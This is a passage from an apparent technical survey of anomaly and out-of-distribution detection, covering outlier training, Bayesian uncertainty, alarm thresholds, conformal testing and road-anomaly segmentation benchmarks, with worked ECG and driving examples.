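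The two groups report different effects of outlier training on accuracy for familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect was negligible, while Li and colleagues found a significant drop. Hendrycks's group mostly fine-tuned trained networks briefly, whereas Li's group used outliers throughout training. That contrast in training probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hendrycks's group reports that training from scratch with outliers can work even better. The two groups also used different networks and outliers. A developer who uses outliers should therefore measure accuracy on familiar data and on data from new scanners or weather, as well as the AUROC for anomalies.

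### An extra class for everything else

Another way to use outliers is to give them their own label. A classifier with K classes gets an extra output, K + 1, for "none of these", and learns this class from the outliers. The extra logit of Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, by contrast, comes from an anomaly score and needs no outliers. The probability of the extra class directly estimates P(unfamiliar | x), which avoids the mismatch that Li and colleagues criticise. However, the estimate is valid only for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training outliers.

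Li and colleagues tested training on outliers with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class for outliers, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. It had learned a boundary between the familiar examples and the outlier examples, and hamsters and mice fell on the familiar side.

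Two outlier classes are very few, and a larger collection would work better. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that, with the same kind of outliers, classifiers that put them in an extra class were less effective than classifiers trained to give them even probabilities. An extra class makes most sense where the likely anomalies share a recognisable structure. A hospital could collect ECGs with detached electrodes and train a class for them, but it has no such collection for diseases it has never seen.

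### Unlimited data and epistemic uncertainty

Ensembles and Bayesian networks don't need outliers for training, but Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models disappears as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, only one model would be plausible, so there would be no disagreement to help detect an unfamiliar input such as an armchair.

They demonstrated the trend by training a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a fixed network. They estimated the uncertainty about the layer's weights with the Laplace approximation described earlier. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection got worse until it approached that of a single model.

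*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an even simpler case. Suppose only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the data show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains at any input, even one far from all the data.

Both examples depend on the assumption that familiar data determine the model's output for every input. Consider an ECG classifier whose logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₁ and x₂ both vary in the training data, unlimited data determine both weights, and the uncertainty vanishes even for an absurd trace at (100, 100). But suppose x₂ is zero in every familiar trace. The data then don't constrain w₂, so if its standard deviation was 1 before training, it is still 1 after a billion traces. For a new trace with x₂ = 3, the logit has a standard deviation of 3.

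A Gaussian process extends this idea to whole functions. It starts with a probability distribution over functions, and a formula called a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this relation depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2)

After one exact observation, the variance of the prediction at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3, where the observation has almost no effect. D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance after many observations as roughly a constant minus the density of the data. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, as an anomaly score should.

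Whether uncertainty outside the range of the data stays high with unlimited data depends on the kernel. Take the rougher kernel exp(−|x − x′|), and suppose unlimited data have determined the function exactly between 0 and 1. At a distance d beyond the end of this interval, the variance is 1 − exp(−2d), or 0.86 at d = 1. More data inside the interval can't reduce it, so epistemic uncertainty does not always vanish as data accumulate. The RBF kernel allows only functions so smooth that knowing one exactly on any interval determines it everywhere. Its uncertainty would therefore vanish everywhere in the limit of unlimited data, although far from the data this would take unrealistically large amounts of data.

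This defence covers some Bayesian models but not the usual neural networks. A very wide ReLU network also behaves like a Gaussian process, and D'Angelo and Henning calculated its kernel. The initial uncertainty varies between inputs, and the kernel does not behave like a measure of distance. They trained such a model on pairs of handwritten digits, and it gave one familiar digit much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. These were the most extreme examples they could find, but they show that a familiar input can get higher uncertainty than an unfamiliar one even when the Bayesian calculation is exact. Networks with cosine units came much closer to the RBF pattern on small problems.

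Requiring high uncertainty away from the data can also conflict with predicting well. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data that follow a regular wave. One used a kernel that assumes repetition, and its test error was 0.014, about half the 0.029 of the other, which used an RBF kernel. The first model was also confident far outside the data because it assumed that the wave continued. That confidence is justified only if the wave does continue, and is dangerous otherwise.

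In practice, training sets are finite and the data only partly determine many of a large network's weights, so ensemble disagreement can remain useful, as Hofman and colleagues found with mutual information on images. The objection therefore describes a trend, and how strong that trend is in large networks is an open question. A hospital that relies on ensemble disagreement should test it again whenever it retrains on a much larger set of familiar patients.

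### Warning of errors instead of novelty

Some researchers accept that uncertainty and unfamiliarity differ but conclude that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should reject wrong answers, whatever their cause. On this view, high uncertainty about an ambiguous but familiar scan is a success, since the answer is likely to be wrong.

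Researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by using their knowledge of which test images were unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of 18 tests, because those errors were on familiar images.

That percentage depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 familiar ECGs and gets 70 wrong. If it also reads 1,000 unfamiliar ECGs and gets them all wrong, the perfect detector catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors and misses 7%. If it reads only ten unfamiliar ECGs and gets them all wrong, the detector catches ten of the 80 errors and misses 88%. In a hospital where new diseases are rare, the detector would miss most wrong answers.

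A perfect novelty detector would also reject many correct answers under covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images, and at one brightness level the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If these images count as unfamiliar, a perfect detector would reject them all, discarding about four correct answers for every wrong one. Correctness is also easier to define than familiarity, because there is no obvious brightness at which an image stops being familiar.

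The researchers compared six monitors in 54 tests, and the monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting errors. Their monitor learned a region of normal features from the training data. When they left out the training images that the classifier got wrong, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with no loss of precision.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that networks trained on partly incorrect labels gave similar scores to unfamiliar images and to familiar images that they misclassified with low confidence. A threshold set to reject unfamiliar inputs therefore also removed many of these mistakes. This helps a doctor who wants fewer wrong answers, but not an engineer who wants to know whether a new kind of patient has started to arrive.

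The engineer's need is a good reason to keep novelty detection as a separate task. A familiar ECG that was misread needs a second reading, but a run of unfamiliar ones may mean that an electrode has failed or that the list of diagnoses is incomplete, and rereading each trace would fix neither problem.

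## Choosing the alarm threshold when anomalies are rare

Developers normally choose the threshold for an anomaly score from familiar data alone. A hospital has thousands of ECGs with listed diagnoses, so it can set the threshold at the value that 95% of their anomaly scores fall below. About 5% of later familiar ECGs will then trigger a false alarm. The hospital can't set the threshold to catch a chosen share of unfamiliar ECGs because it has no representative sample of them. A threshold that catches 95% of traces with detached electrodes may catch a much smaller share of traces with unlisted diseases.

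### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital records 10,000 ECGs, of which 20 are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones and gives a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones:

true alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
false alarms: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

Only 19 of the 518 alarms are real, which is 3.7%. More generally, let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. Then

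share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, this is close to πr / f. If unfamiliar ECGs became half as common, the share of alarms that are real would also fall by about half, even with the same detector.

AUROC does not depend on π, so it can't reveal this problem. If the familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector above has an AUROC of 0.99. Raising its threshold until only 0.1% of familiar ECGs trigger an alarm would leave the AUROC unchanged and cut the false alarms from 499 to about 10, but the detector would then catch only about 12 of the 20 unfamiliar ECGs. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes the same point about factory inspection, where a good AUROC does not determine how many defects an alarm catches at a fixed threshold.

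*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false alarms in surveillance video at 10 frames a second, with thresholds set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. The median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, even when the detectors ran on the data set used to calibrate them. Rarity alone can't explain that many false alarms in an hour of 36,000 frames. The detectors also separated normal from anomalous frames poorly.

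### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how much harm mistakes cause. The standard guide for wrong answers is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a referral has a penalty of c, the model should refer any input whose most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so a referral is better when 1 − p is greater than c.

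Suppose a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad as referring an ECG to a cardiologist. Then c is 1/50, or 0.02, and the model should refer every ECG on which its confidence is below 98%. At 97% confidence, answering is as bad, on average, as 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 referrals, and at 99% it is as bad as half a referral. If a referral is five times as bad at night, the nighttime threshold falls to 90%.

Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these are impossible to know exactly in practice. Suppose an overconfident model reads 1,000 ECGs with 99% confidence but gets only 900 right. The rule refers none of them, and the 100 wrong answers are as bad as 5,000 referrals, whereas referring every ECG would have meant only 1,000. Calibration would correct the overconfidence, but only on familiar ECGs.

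The same arithmetic applies to anomaly alarms. Suppose overlooking an unfamiliar ECG is as bad as having to check 50 alarms. The detector above requires 518 checks and prevents 19 oversights, a benefit equivalent to 950 checks. The hospital should therefore keep this alarm even though 96% of its warnings are false, provided that staff stay equally careful through all 518 checks. If tired staff overlook half of the real anomalies, the benefit falls to 475 checks, less than the 518 required. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, note that hospitals often retire alert rules with too many false alarms and that clinicians may ignore the rules that remain.

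### The risk-coverage curve

A hospital with labelled test data can also choose a confidence threshold by measuring errors directly. At each threshold, coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 familiar ECGs by confidence. It gets 6 of the top 600 wrong, 24 of the next 300 and 40 of the last 100. The table gives the total of referrals and wrong answers, again counting each wrong answer as 50 referrals.

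| ECGs answered | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 7.0% | 3,500 |
| 900 | 90% | 3.3% | 1,600 |
| 600 | 60% | 1.0% | 700 |
| 0 | 0% | none | 1,000 |

Answering 600 ECGs and referring 400 costs the least of these choices. This agrees with Chow's rule, because the model gets 8% of the middle group wrong, and referral is cheaper once the error rate exceeds 2%. But the curve uses confidence only to rank the ECGs, so the hospital can find this threshold even if the model is badly calibrated.

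For language models, Dietterich suggests reporting how many inputs a system must reject to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 95% or 99%. A hospital could use the same measure. Dietterich cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which a classifier reached an error rate of 5% by rejecting about 15% of its inputs. An answer counted as right if the correct class was among the five most probable. Hofman and colleagues instead averaged over every rejection rate, which is convenient for comparing methods but includes rates that no hospital would use.

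A risk curve measured on familiar data can greatly underestimate the risk when unfamiliar cases appear. Suppose a model answers 600 familiar cases at a given threshold and makes 6 errors, a risk of 1.0%. If 20 patients with a disease the model cannot diagnose also arrive, and it answers all of them with high confidence, those 20 answers are all wrong. The model has then made 26 errors in 620 answers, and the risk at that threshold is 4.2%.

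### Conformal testing

Conformal testing turns any anomaly score into an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Divide the familiar data into two parts, and use only one of them to build the detector. Then keep the detector fixed.
2. Compute the anomaly scores of the n familiar inputs in the other part, called the calibration set.
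3. Compute the score of the new input, and count how many calibration scores are at least as high.
4. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if p is at most the chosen false-alarm rate, α.

With 999 calibration ECGs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the system raises an alarm when nine or fewer of them score at least as high as the new ECG, since (1 + 9) / 1,000 = 0.01.

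The guarantee holds because, if the new ECG is familiar, nothing distinguishes it in advance from the 999 others. Its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten is 1%. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 ECGs is equally probable. Independent draws from the same group of patients satisfy it. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

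The size of the calibration set limits how strict the alarm can be. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). For 50 ECGs that is about 2%, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off.

The guarantee does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. A detector that gave each ECG a random score would still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but would miss 99% of the unfamiliar ECGs. Limiting misses requires examples of what the alarm should catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) can control the miss rate because fire is a known kind of event that developers can collect pictures of.

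The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate for a single fixed set. With 999 ECGs and a target of 1%, it is a Beta(10, 990) distribution, so nine in ten hospitals would have a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested this with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the false-alarm rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

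A hospital that wants more assurance can raise its p-values slightly. One correction by Bates and colleagues makes them valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Raising the p-values also makes the system miss more anomalies.

If the mix of familiar patients changes, exchangeability fails. A hospital that starts treating more elderly patients can give more weight to elderly patients' ECGs in the calibration set. But Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that reweighting can't correct for kinds of patient missing from that set.

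Signals recorded over time also break exchangeability, because each measurement depends on earlier ones. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) learns to give more weight to the past scores most comparable to the new one. The bound on the false alarm rate then becomes the target α plus a penalty for how far the scores are from exchangeable. If swapping the new score with any past one changes the probability of any event by at most 0.02, a 1% target guarantees only a false alarm rate below 3%.

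### Limiting the share of false alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% would give about 100 false alarms on the 9,980 familiar ECGs, five times the number of unfamiliar ones. A hospital that reviews recordings in batches can instead limit the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure limits the false discovery rate for conformal p-values even though they all depend on the same calibration set, but again only on average over calibration sets.

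This procedure needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. To flag 20 of 10,000 ECGs with a false discovery rate of 10%, the 20th smallest p-value must be at most 20 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.0002. With 999 calibration ECGs, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags either no ECGs or at least 100. To flag only 20, the hospital would need at least 4,999 calibration ECGs.

### Repeated tests

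A car can't wait for a batch to finish. If it tests 10 images a second at a 1% false-alarm rate, it makes 36,000 tests an hour and raises about 360 false alarms. Reducing this to one false alarm every ten hours while testing each image separately would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 360,000, and so at least 359,999 calibration images. Such a strict threshold would also miss many more anomalies.

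The simplest way to combine evidence over time is to raise the alarm only if the signal persists, for example over three images in a row. A shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next, so with a 1% false alarm rate per image, three in a row are more likely than the one in a million expected if the images were independent. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

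Hauskrecht and colleagues used persistence to look for unusual treatment decisions in the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. They scored each decision twice as 1 minus its predicted probability, once from the patient's state before the decision and once from the state at the next daily check, and used the lower score. A decision triggered an alert only if it looked unusual both times. Experts reviewed 222 alerts and judged between 25% and 66% of them to be true, depending on the kind of decision and how unusual it was. The study did not compare these alerts with alerts based on a single score, so it doesn't show how much persistence helped.

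Combining p-values with a standard formula can fail because the p-values share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the new p-values will tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues analysed Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, the method's false-alarm rate was 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

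A more careful approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the inputs are still familiar. The system starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each input, multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 when the inputs are familiar. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If the inputs stay familiar, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs. One suitable factor is 0.5 / √p, where p is the input's p-value. This factor is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.71 when p is 0.5. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row therefore raise the stake from 1 to 125 and trigger an alarm, while a single 0.01 followed by ordinary p-values does not.

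Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that this bound does not automatically hold when a system reuses a fixed calibration set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) solves this by working out how the next rank depends on the earlier ones and adjusting the bets to match.

A long run of familiar inputs can also delay the alarm, because most bets lose while nothing is wrong. With the factor above, 100 familiar inputs typically shrink the stake to about 0.000000004. The system would then need 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise an alarm, instead of three. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids most of this loss by dividing the initial stake among many bettors, with a new one starting at each input. A bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the familiar period.

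One test of the method used the entropy scores of an image classifier that received 8,000 clean photographs and then distorted ones. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% limit on false alarms over the whole run, the median delay after the change was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method. At 10 images a second, a 51-image delay lasts about five seconds, which is short enough for detecting a dirty camera lens but probably too long for an obstacle in the road. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that familiar inputs are independent, which successive images from a drive are not.

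Older methods such as CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change, usually control the average time until a false alarm. They will eventually raise a false alarm, but their detection delay need not grow with the time already spent monitoring. Liu, Prinster and Orabona proved that some growth in the delay is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit. A carmaker that can accept one false alarm every few thousand hours may therefore prefer the older guarantee.

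Drift alarms also do not show whether a change is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that betting on conformal p-values does not in general separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In one simulation, a change that cut accuracy by more than 10% was detected in only a small fraction of runs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds that conformal monitors tend to react after performance has fallen and do not identify which patients are affected. After a drift alarm, a hospital still needs a sample of recent ECGs with confirmed diagnoses to check whether its model has become less accurate.

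## Detecting unknown objects on the road

An unknown object on the road may fill only a small part of an otherwise familiar scene, so a car's camera system has to locate it rather than give one answer for the whole image, as a hospital's classifier does for an ECG. Most research on road anomalies therefore builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel.

### From pixels to objects

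Suppose a front camera photographs an armchair in the lane. A typical system processes the frame in four steps:

1. It resizes the image, for example to 1024 by 1024 pixels, and runs the segmentation network.
2. For each pixel, the network computes a probability for every known class. Many systems use 19 classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, including road, car, person and sky.
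3. The most probable class becomes the pixel's label, and 1 minus its probability becomes the pixel's anomaly score.
4. The system marks every pixel whose score is above the threshold and joins neighbouring marked pixels into objects.

If the network gives a patch of tarmac a 98% probability of being road, the patch's score is 0.02. If it gives the armchair a 55% probability of being a car, the armchair's score is 0.45, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3 and raises an alarm. But the network may give the seat a 95% probability of being part of a car and have high uncertainty only at the legs. The system would then report a few small fragments instead of the whole chair.

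Object detectors output a list of boxes, each with a class, and learn in training to treat anything without a label as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a detector can miss an unknown object without any warning, because an object without a box has no score. A segmentation network, by contrast, gives every pixel a score.

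### False alarms at object borders

Pixel anomaly scores often rise along the outlines of ordinary objects, partly because segmentation networks usually compute logits on a coarser grid than the image and then interpolate. If the logits for "car" and "road" are 6 and 0 on a parked car, and 0 and 6 on the road beside it, interpolation gives 3 and 3 halfway between them. The confidence drops from 99.8% to 50%, so the border has an anomaly score of 0.5, higher than the armchair's 0.45. Maximum logit has the same problem, because the largest logit falls from 6 to 3.

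At the border between two known classes, the network is unsure only about which of them a pixel belongs to. This can still affect many pixels. A car that measures 200 by 100 pixels has an outline of about 600 pixels, so a band three pixels wide along it contains about 1,800.

Methods that score whole regions reduce this problem. Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, proposes about 100 regions. Each region has one set of class probabilities and a mask that gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. On the border, the car's mask and the road's mask might each have a value of 0.5. If the network gives both classes a probability of 98%, the pixel's total support is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.98. On the armchair, no mask for a known class may have a high value, so the total might be only 0.1. A 2023 method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", treats a region as anomalous if it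 has low support from every known class. A softmax for each pixel can't show this difference, because its probabilities always add up to one.

Region methods can still miss small objects. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, add a search for holes in the road to an earlier region method called Maskomaly:

1. Take the region that the network uses for the road. In their network, it is always the 20th one.
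2. Trace the region's outline and fill it in.
3. Subtract the original road region. The gaps that remain may be cars, people or unknown objects.
4. Crop each gap from the photograph and compare it with descriptions of the 19 known classes, using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts.
5. Dismiss the gap if CLIP is more than 80% confident in a known class. Otherwise, give it an anomaly score of 0.99.

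Searching the road region for holes raised average precision (AP) from 17% to 67% on photographs of small obstacles. The method needs no retraining, but a developer who changes the network has to find the road region again. The search may miss an object at the edge of the road, because the object can leave a notch in the region's outline instead of a hole. The method also depends on some knowledge of anomalies, since Maskomaly relies on four regions that its developers chose because they responded to unusual objects.

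### What the main tests contain

Three datasets dominate research with cameras. Lost and Found contains photographs of objects that researchers placed on real streets. Fishyscapes reuses some of these photographs and adds a set of edited ones. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks, one for anomalies in general and one for small obstacles. The image counts in the table come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The descriptions of the anomalies follow those by Yan and Elger and by Nekrasov and colleagues.

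| Test | Validation images | Test images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 | 275 | Small objects placed on real roads |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 | 1,000 | Objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan Anomaly | 10 | 100 | Varied objects in photographs from the web |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle | 30 | 327 | Small road hazards, some at night or in bad weather |

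In all of these tests, an anomaly is an object that belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A cow on the road counts as an anomaly, but an overturned truck, though just as dangerous, does not because "truck" is a known class.

The organisers publish the answers to the validation images but keep the test answers secret. Researchers often report validation scores, which can depend on very few images. The Anomaly track's validation set has ten, so one difficult image can noticeably change the score.

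### Progress since 2022

Scores on some of these tests have risen quickly. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their method, layout-aware road anomaly detection, with earlier ones. The table gives some of their AP figures in percent.

| Method | Year | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | 49.1 | 5.0 | not listed |
| RbA | 2023 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 70.8 |
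| UNO | 2024 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| PixOOD | 2026 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 96.6 | 90.6 | 77.8 |

Plain softmax confidence is far behind. He and colleagues list it at 28% on the Anomaly track and 1.3% on Lost and Found.

No method in the table has the best score in every column. LARAD scores highest on the Anomaly track, almost 28 points above PixOOD, but is about 16 points below PixOOD on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this weakness to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated objects. A carmaker that chose a detector from one column could therefore get one that performs poorly on the hazards tested in another.

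False-alarm rates vary even more. FPR95 in these tests is the share of normal pixels that trigger an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. LARAD's FPR95 on the Obstacle track is 0.07%. If that rate applied to every pixel of a 1024 by 1024 frame, the number of false alarms would be

1,048,576 × 0.0007 ≈ 734 pixels

The 734 false pixels would together fill a square of about 27 by 27 pixels. If an armchair close to the car covers 100 by 100 pixels, the detector catches 9,500 of them, and 93% of all marked pixels belong to the armchair. That share falls to 11% for a distant box that covers only 10 by 10 pixels, because the detector catches just 95 of them. The location of the false pixels also matters, because the system can discard scattered pixels as noise, but a single clump looks like an obstacle.

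On Lost and Found, LARAD's FPR95 is 11.58%, which would mean about 121,000 false-positive pixels in the same frame. PixOOD's is 0.54%, which would mean about 5,700.

Small differences between published scores mean little. Mask2Anomaly, another region method, has an AP of 46% on Lost and Found in Mu and colleagues' comparison, but 69% in Yan and Elger's. That gap is larger than most improvements that new papers report.

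### Making anomalies for training

Many of these methods use outlier exposure, which, as described earlier, means training on unfamiliar examples. Developers commonly create these examples by cutting objects out of everyday photographs and pasting them into street scenes. Mu and colleagues argue that this teaches a network to look for unusual textures, so it may ignore a traffic cone in the middle of the lane. Cones and rubbish bins are common beside the road, so one in the lane is unusual only in its position.

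To teach a network about such anomalies of place, Mu and colleagues made a training set called Logic-6K:

1. They took objects that already appear in Cityscapes scenes but don't belong on the road.
2. They pasted these objects onto the road at random positions.
3. People removed the implausible results, such as floating objects or ones with the wrong perspective.

This produced more than 6,000 images. LARAD also has a component that compares each patch of the image with its neighbours. Adding Logic-6K to two other sets of training anomalies raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 photographs. This is weak evidence that the network learned about position, because RoadAnomaly mostly shows animals, rocks and debris, which look unusual wherever they are. The extra images may also have helped just by adding more examples. A direct test would compare the network's output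 on photographs of the same cone in the lane and beside it.

The same experiments show that LARAD depends only partly on uncertainty. The network first computes a map of 1 minus the confidence, and a second stage then examines only patches that score above 0.1. If the first stage labels a misplaced bin as part of a wall with 95% confidence, the bin scores 0.05 and the second stage does not examine it directly. When Mu and colleagues replaced the map with one that marked every patch as suspicious, AP fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%, while FPR95 rose from 4.0% to 5.6%. Uncertainty therefore helped to reduce false alarms, but most of the detector's performance came from other sources, including its training on artificial anomalies.

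Ilyas and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add unknown objects to street scenes, either on free road or in place of known objects. They chose the objects by asking ChatGPT for a list of things that would be unusual on a street. The generator sometimes replaces a car with another car instead of the requested object, such as a penguin. Training on that image would teach a detector that cars are unknown objects, so a second model checks each result. The researchers then trained an ordinary object detector with one extra class for everything unknown.

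The results are for whole objects, not individual pixels. On the Obstacle photographs, the detector found 474 of 557 unknown objects and raised 471 false alarms. A detector trained without the painted objects found only 142, with 144 false alarms. On Lost and Found, the new detector found 1,245 of 1,928 objects but raised 2,565 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its detections were wrong. Its accuracy on known objects fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

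### Adding knowledge from language

Road detectors also raise false alarms on harmless scenery. An oddly shaped cloud may differ from the skies in the training photographs even though "sky" is still the right label. Models such as CLIP have seen many more skies, and He and colleagues use this knowledge to correct the segmentation network. For each class, their method combines three numbers:

support = 0.7 × network confidence + 0.2 × text similarity + 0.1 × image similarity

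Text similarity measures how closely a pixel's features match a class's description. Image similarity compares the whole photograph with that description. The anomaly score is 1 minus the support of the best class.

Suppose the network is 50% confident that a cloud is sky and 50% confident that an armchair is a car. Confidence alone gives both a score of 0.5. If the text similarity is 0.9 for the cloud and 0.2 for the armchair, and the image similarity is 0.5 for both, the new scores are

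cloud: 1 − (0.35 + 0.18 + 0.05) = 0.42
armchair: 1 − (0.35 + 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.56

The method builds on the Mask2Anomaly network and raised its AP on Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%. FPR95 worsened from 4.4% to 8.4%, so the method ranked more of the anomalies near the top but was worse at catching the hardest ones. On the Anomaly track, AP rose from 88.7% to 95.1%, while a score that counts whole regions barely changed, from 48.6% to 48.7%. This suggests that much of the gain came from cleaner pixel maps rather than from finding more objects. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand using several data sets, so a new city or camera may need different ones.

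A fixed list of classes is still a problem with language models. When Yan and Elger compare a gap in the road with 19 descriptions, CLIP's probabilities again add up to one, so CLIP has to match even an armchair to a known class. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" lets CLIP assign probability outside the known classes. This raised AP on Lost and Found from 67% to 75%, but made almost no difference on the other tests.

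### Why laser scans are harder

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It works in the dark and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, but a small object far away may reflect only a few pulses.

The main public test is STU, a data set by Nekrasov and colleagues. They drove a car with a LiDAR sensor and eight cameras past objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. For most recordings, they placed the objects on a quiet road themselves, but two of the 70 recordings show objects that were already on public roads, including a bucket on a highway. The researchers chose objects that didn't appear in the training data, so STU does not test whether a model can detect familiar objects in unusual places.

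A deep ensemble of three networks reached an AUROC of 90.9% on the validation recordings, but an AP of only 6.9%. The two figures differ so much because anomalous points are rare. According to *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points in the validation scans are anomalous, or about one in 2,200.

An average scan has about 99,000 points, including 45 anomalous ones. An AUROC of 90.9% means that 9.1% of familiar points rank above an anomalous point on average:

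0.091 × 99,000 ≈ 9,000 points

This is an error of 9% in AUROC. AP depends on how many familiar points are marked for each anomalous one, here 9,000 against 45. If all 45 ranked at that position, only about 0.5% of the marked points would be anomalous. The ensemble's AP is higher than that because some anomalous points rank near the top. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, the ensemble would also have to mark 37% of the familiar ones, or about 72 million points across the validation set.

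The ensemble was still the best of the five simple methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tried. On the separate test recordings, its average precision was 5.2%, compared with 0.95% for maximum logit and 0.11% for Monte Carlo dropout. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute its lower false-alarm rate to disagreement between the networks. A single network labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty, probably because many anomalies stand where known objects usually do.

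### Synthetic bumps in the road

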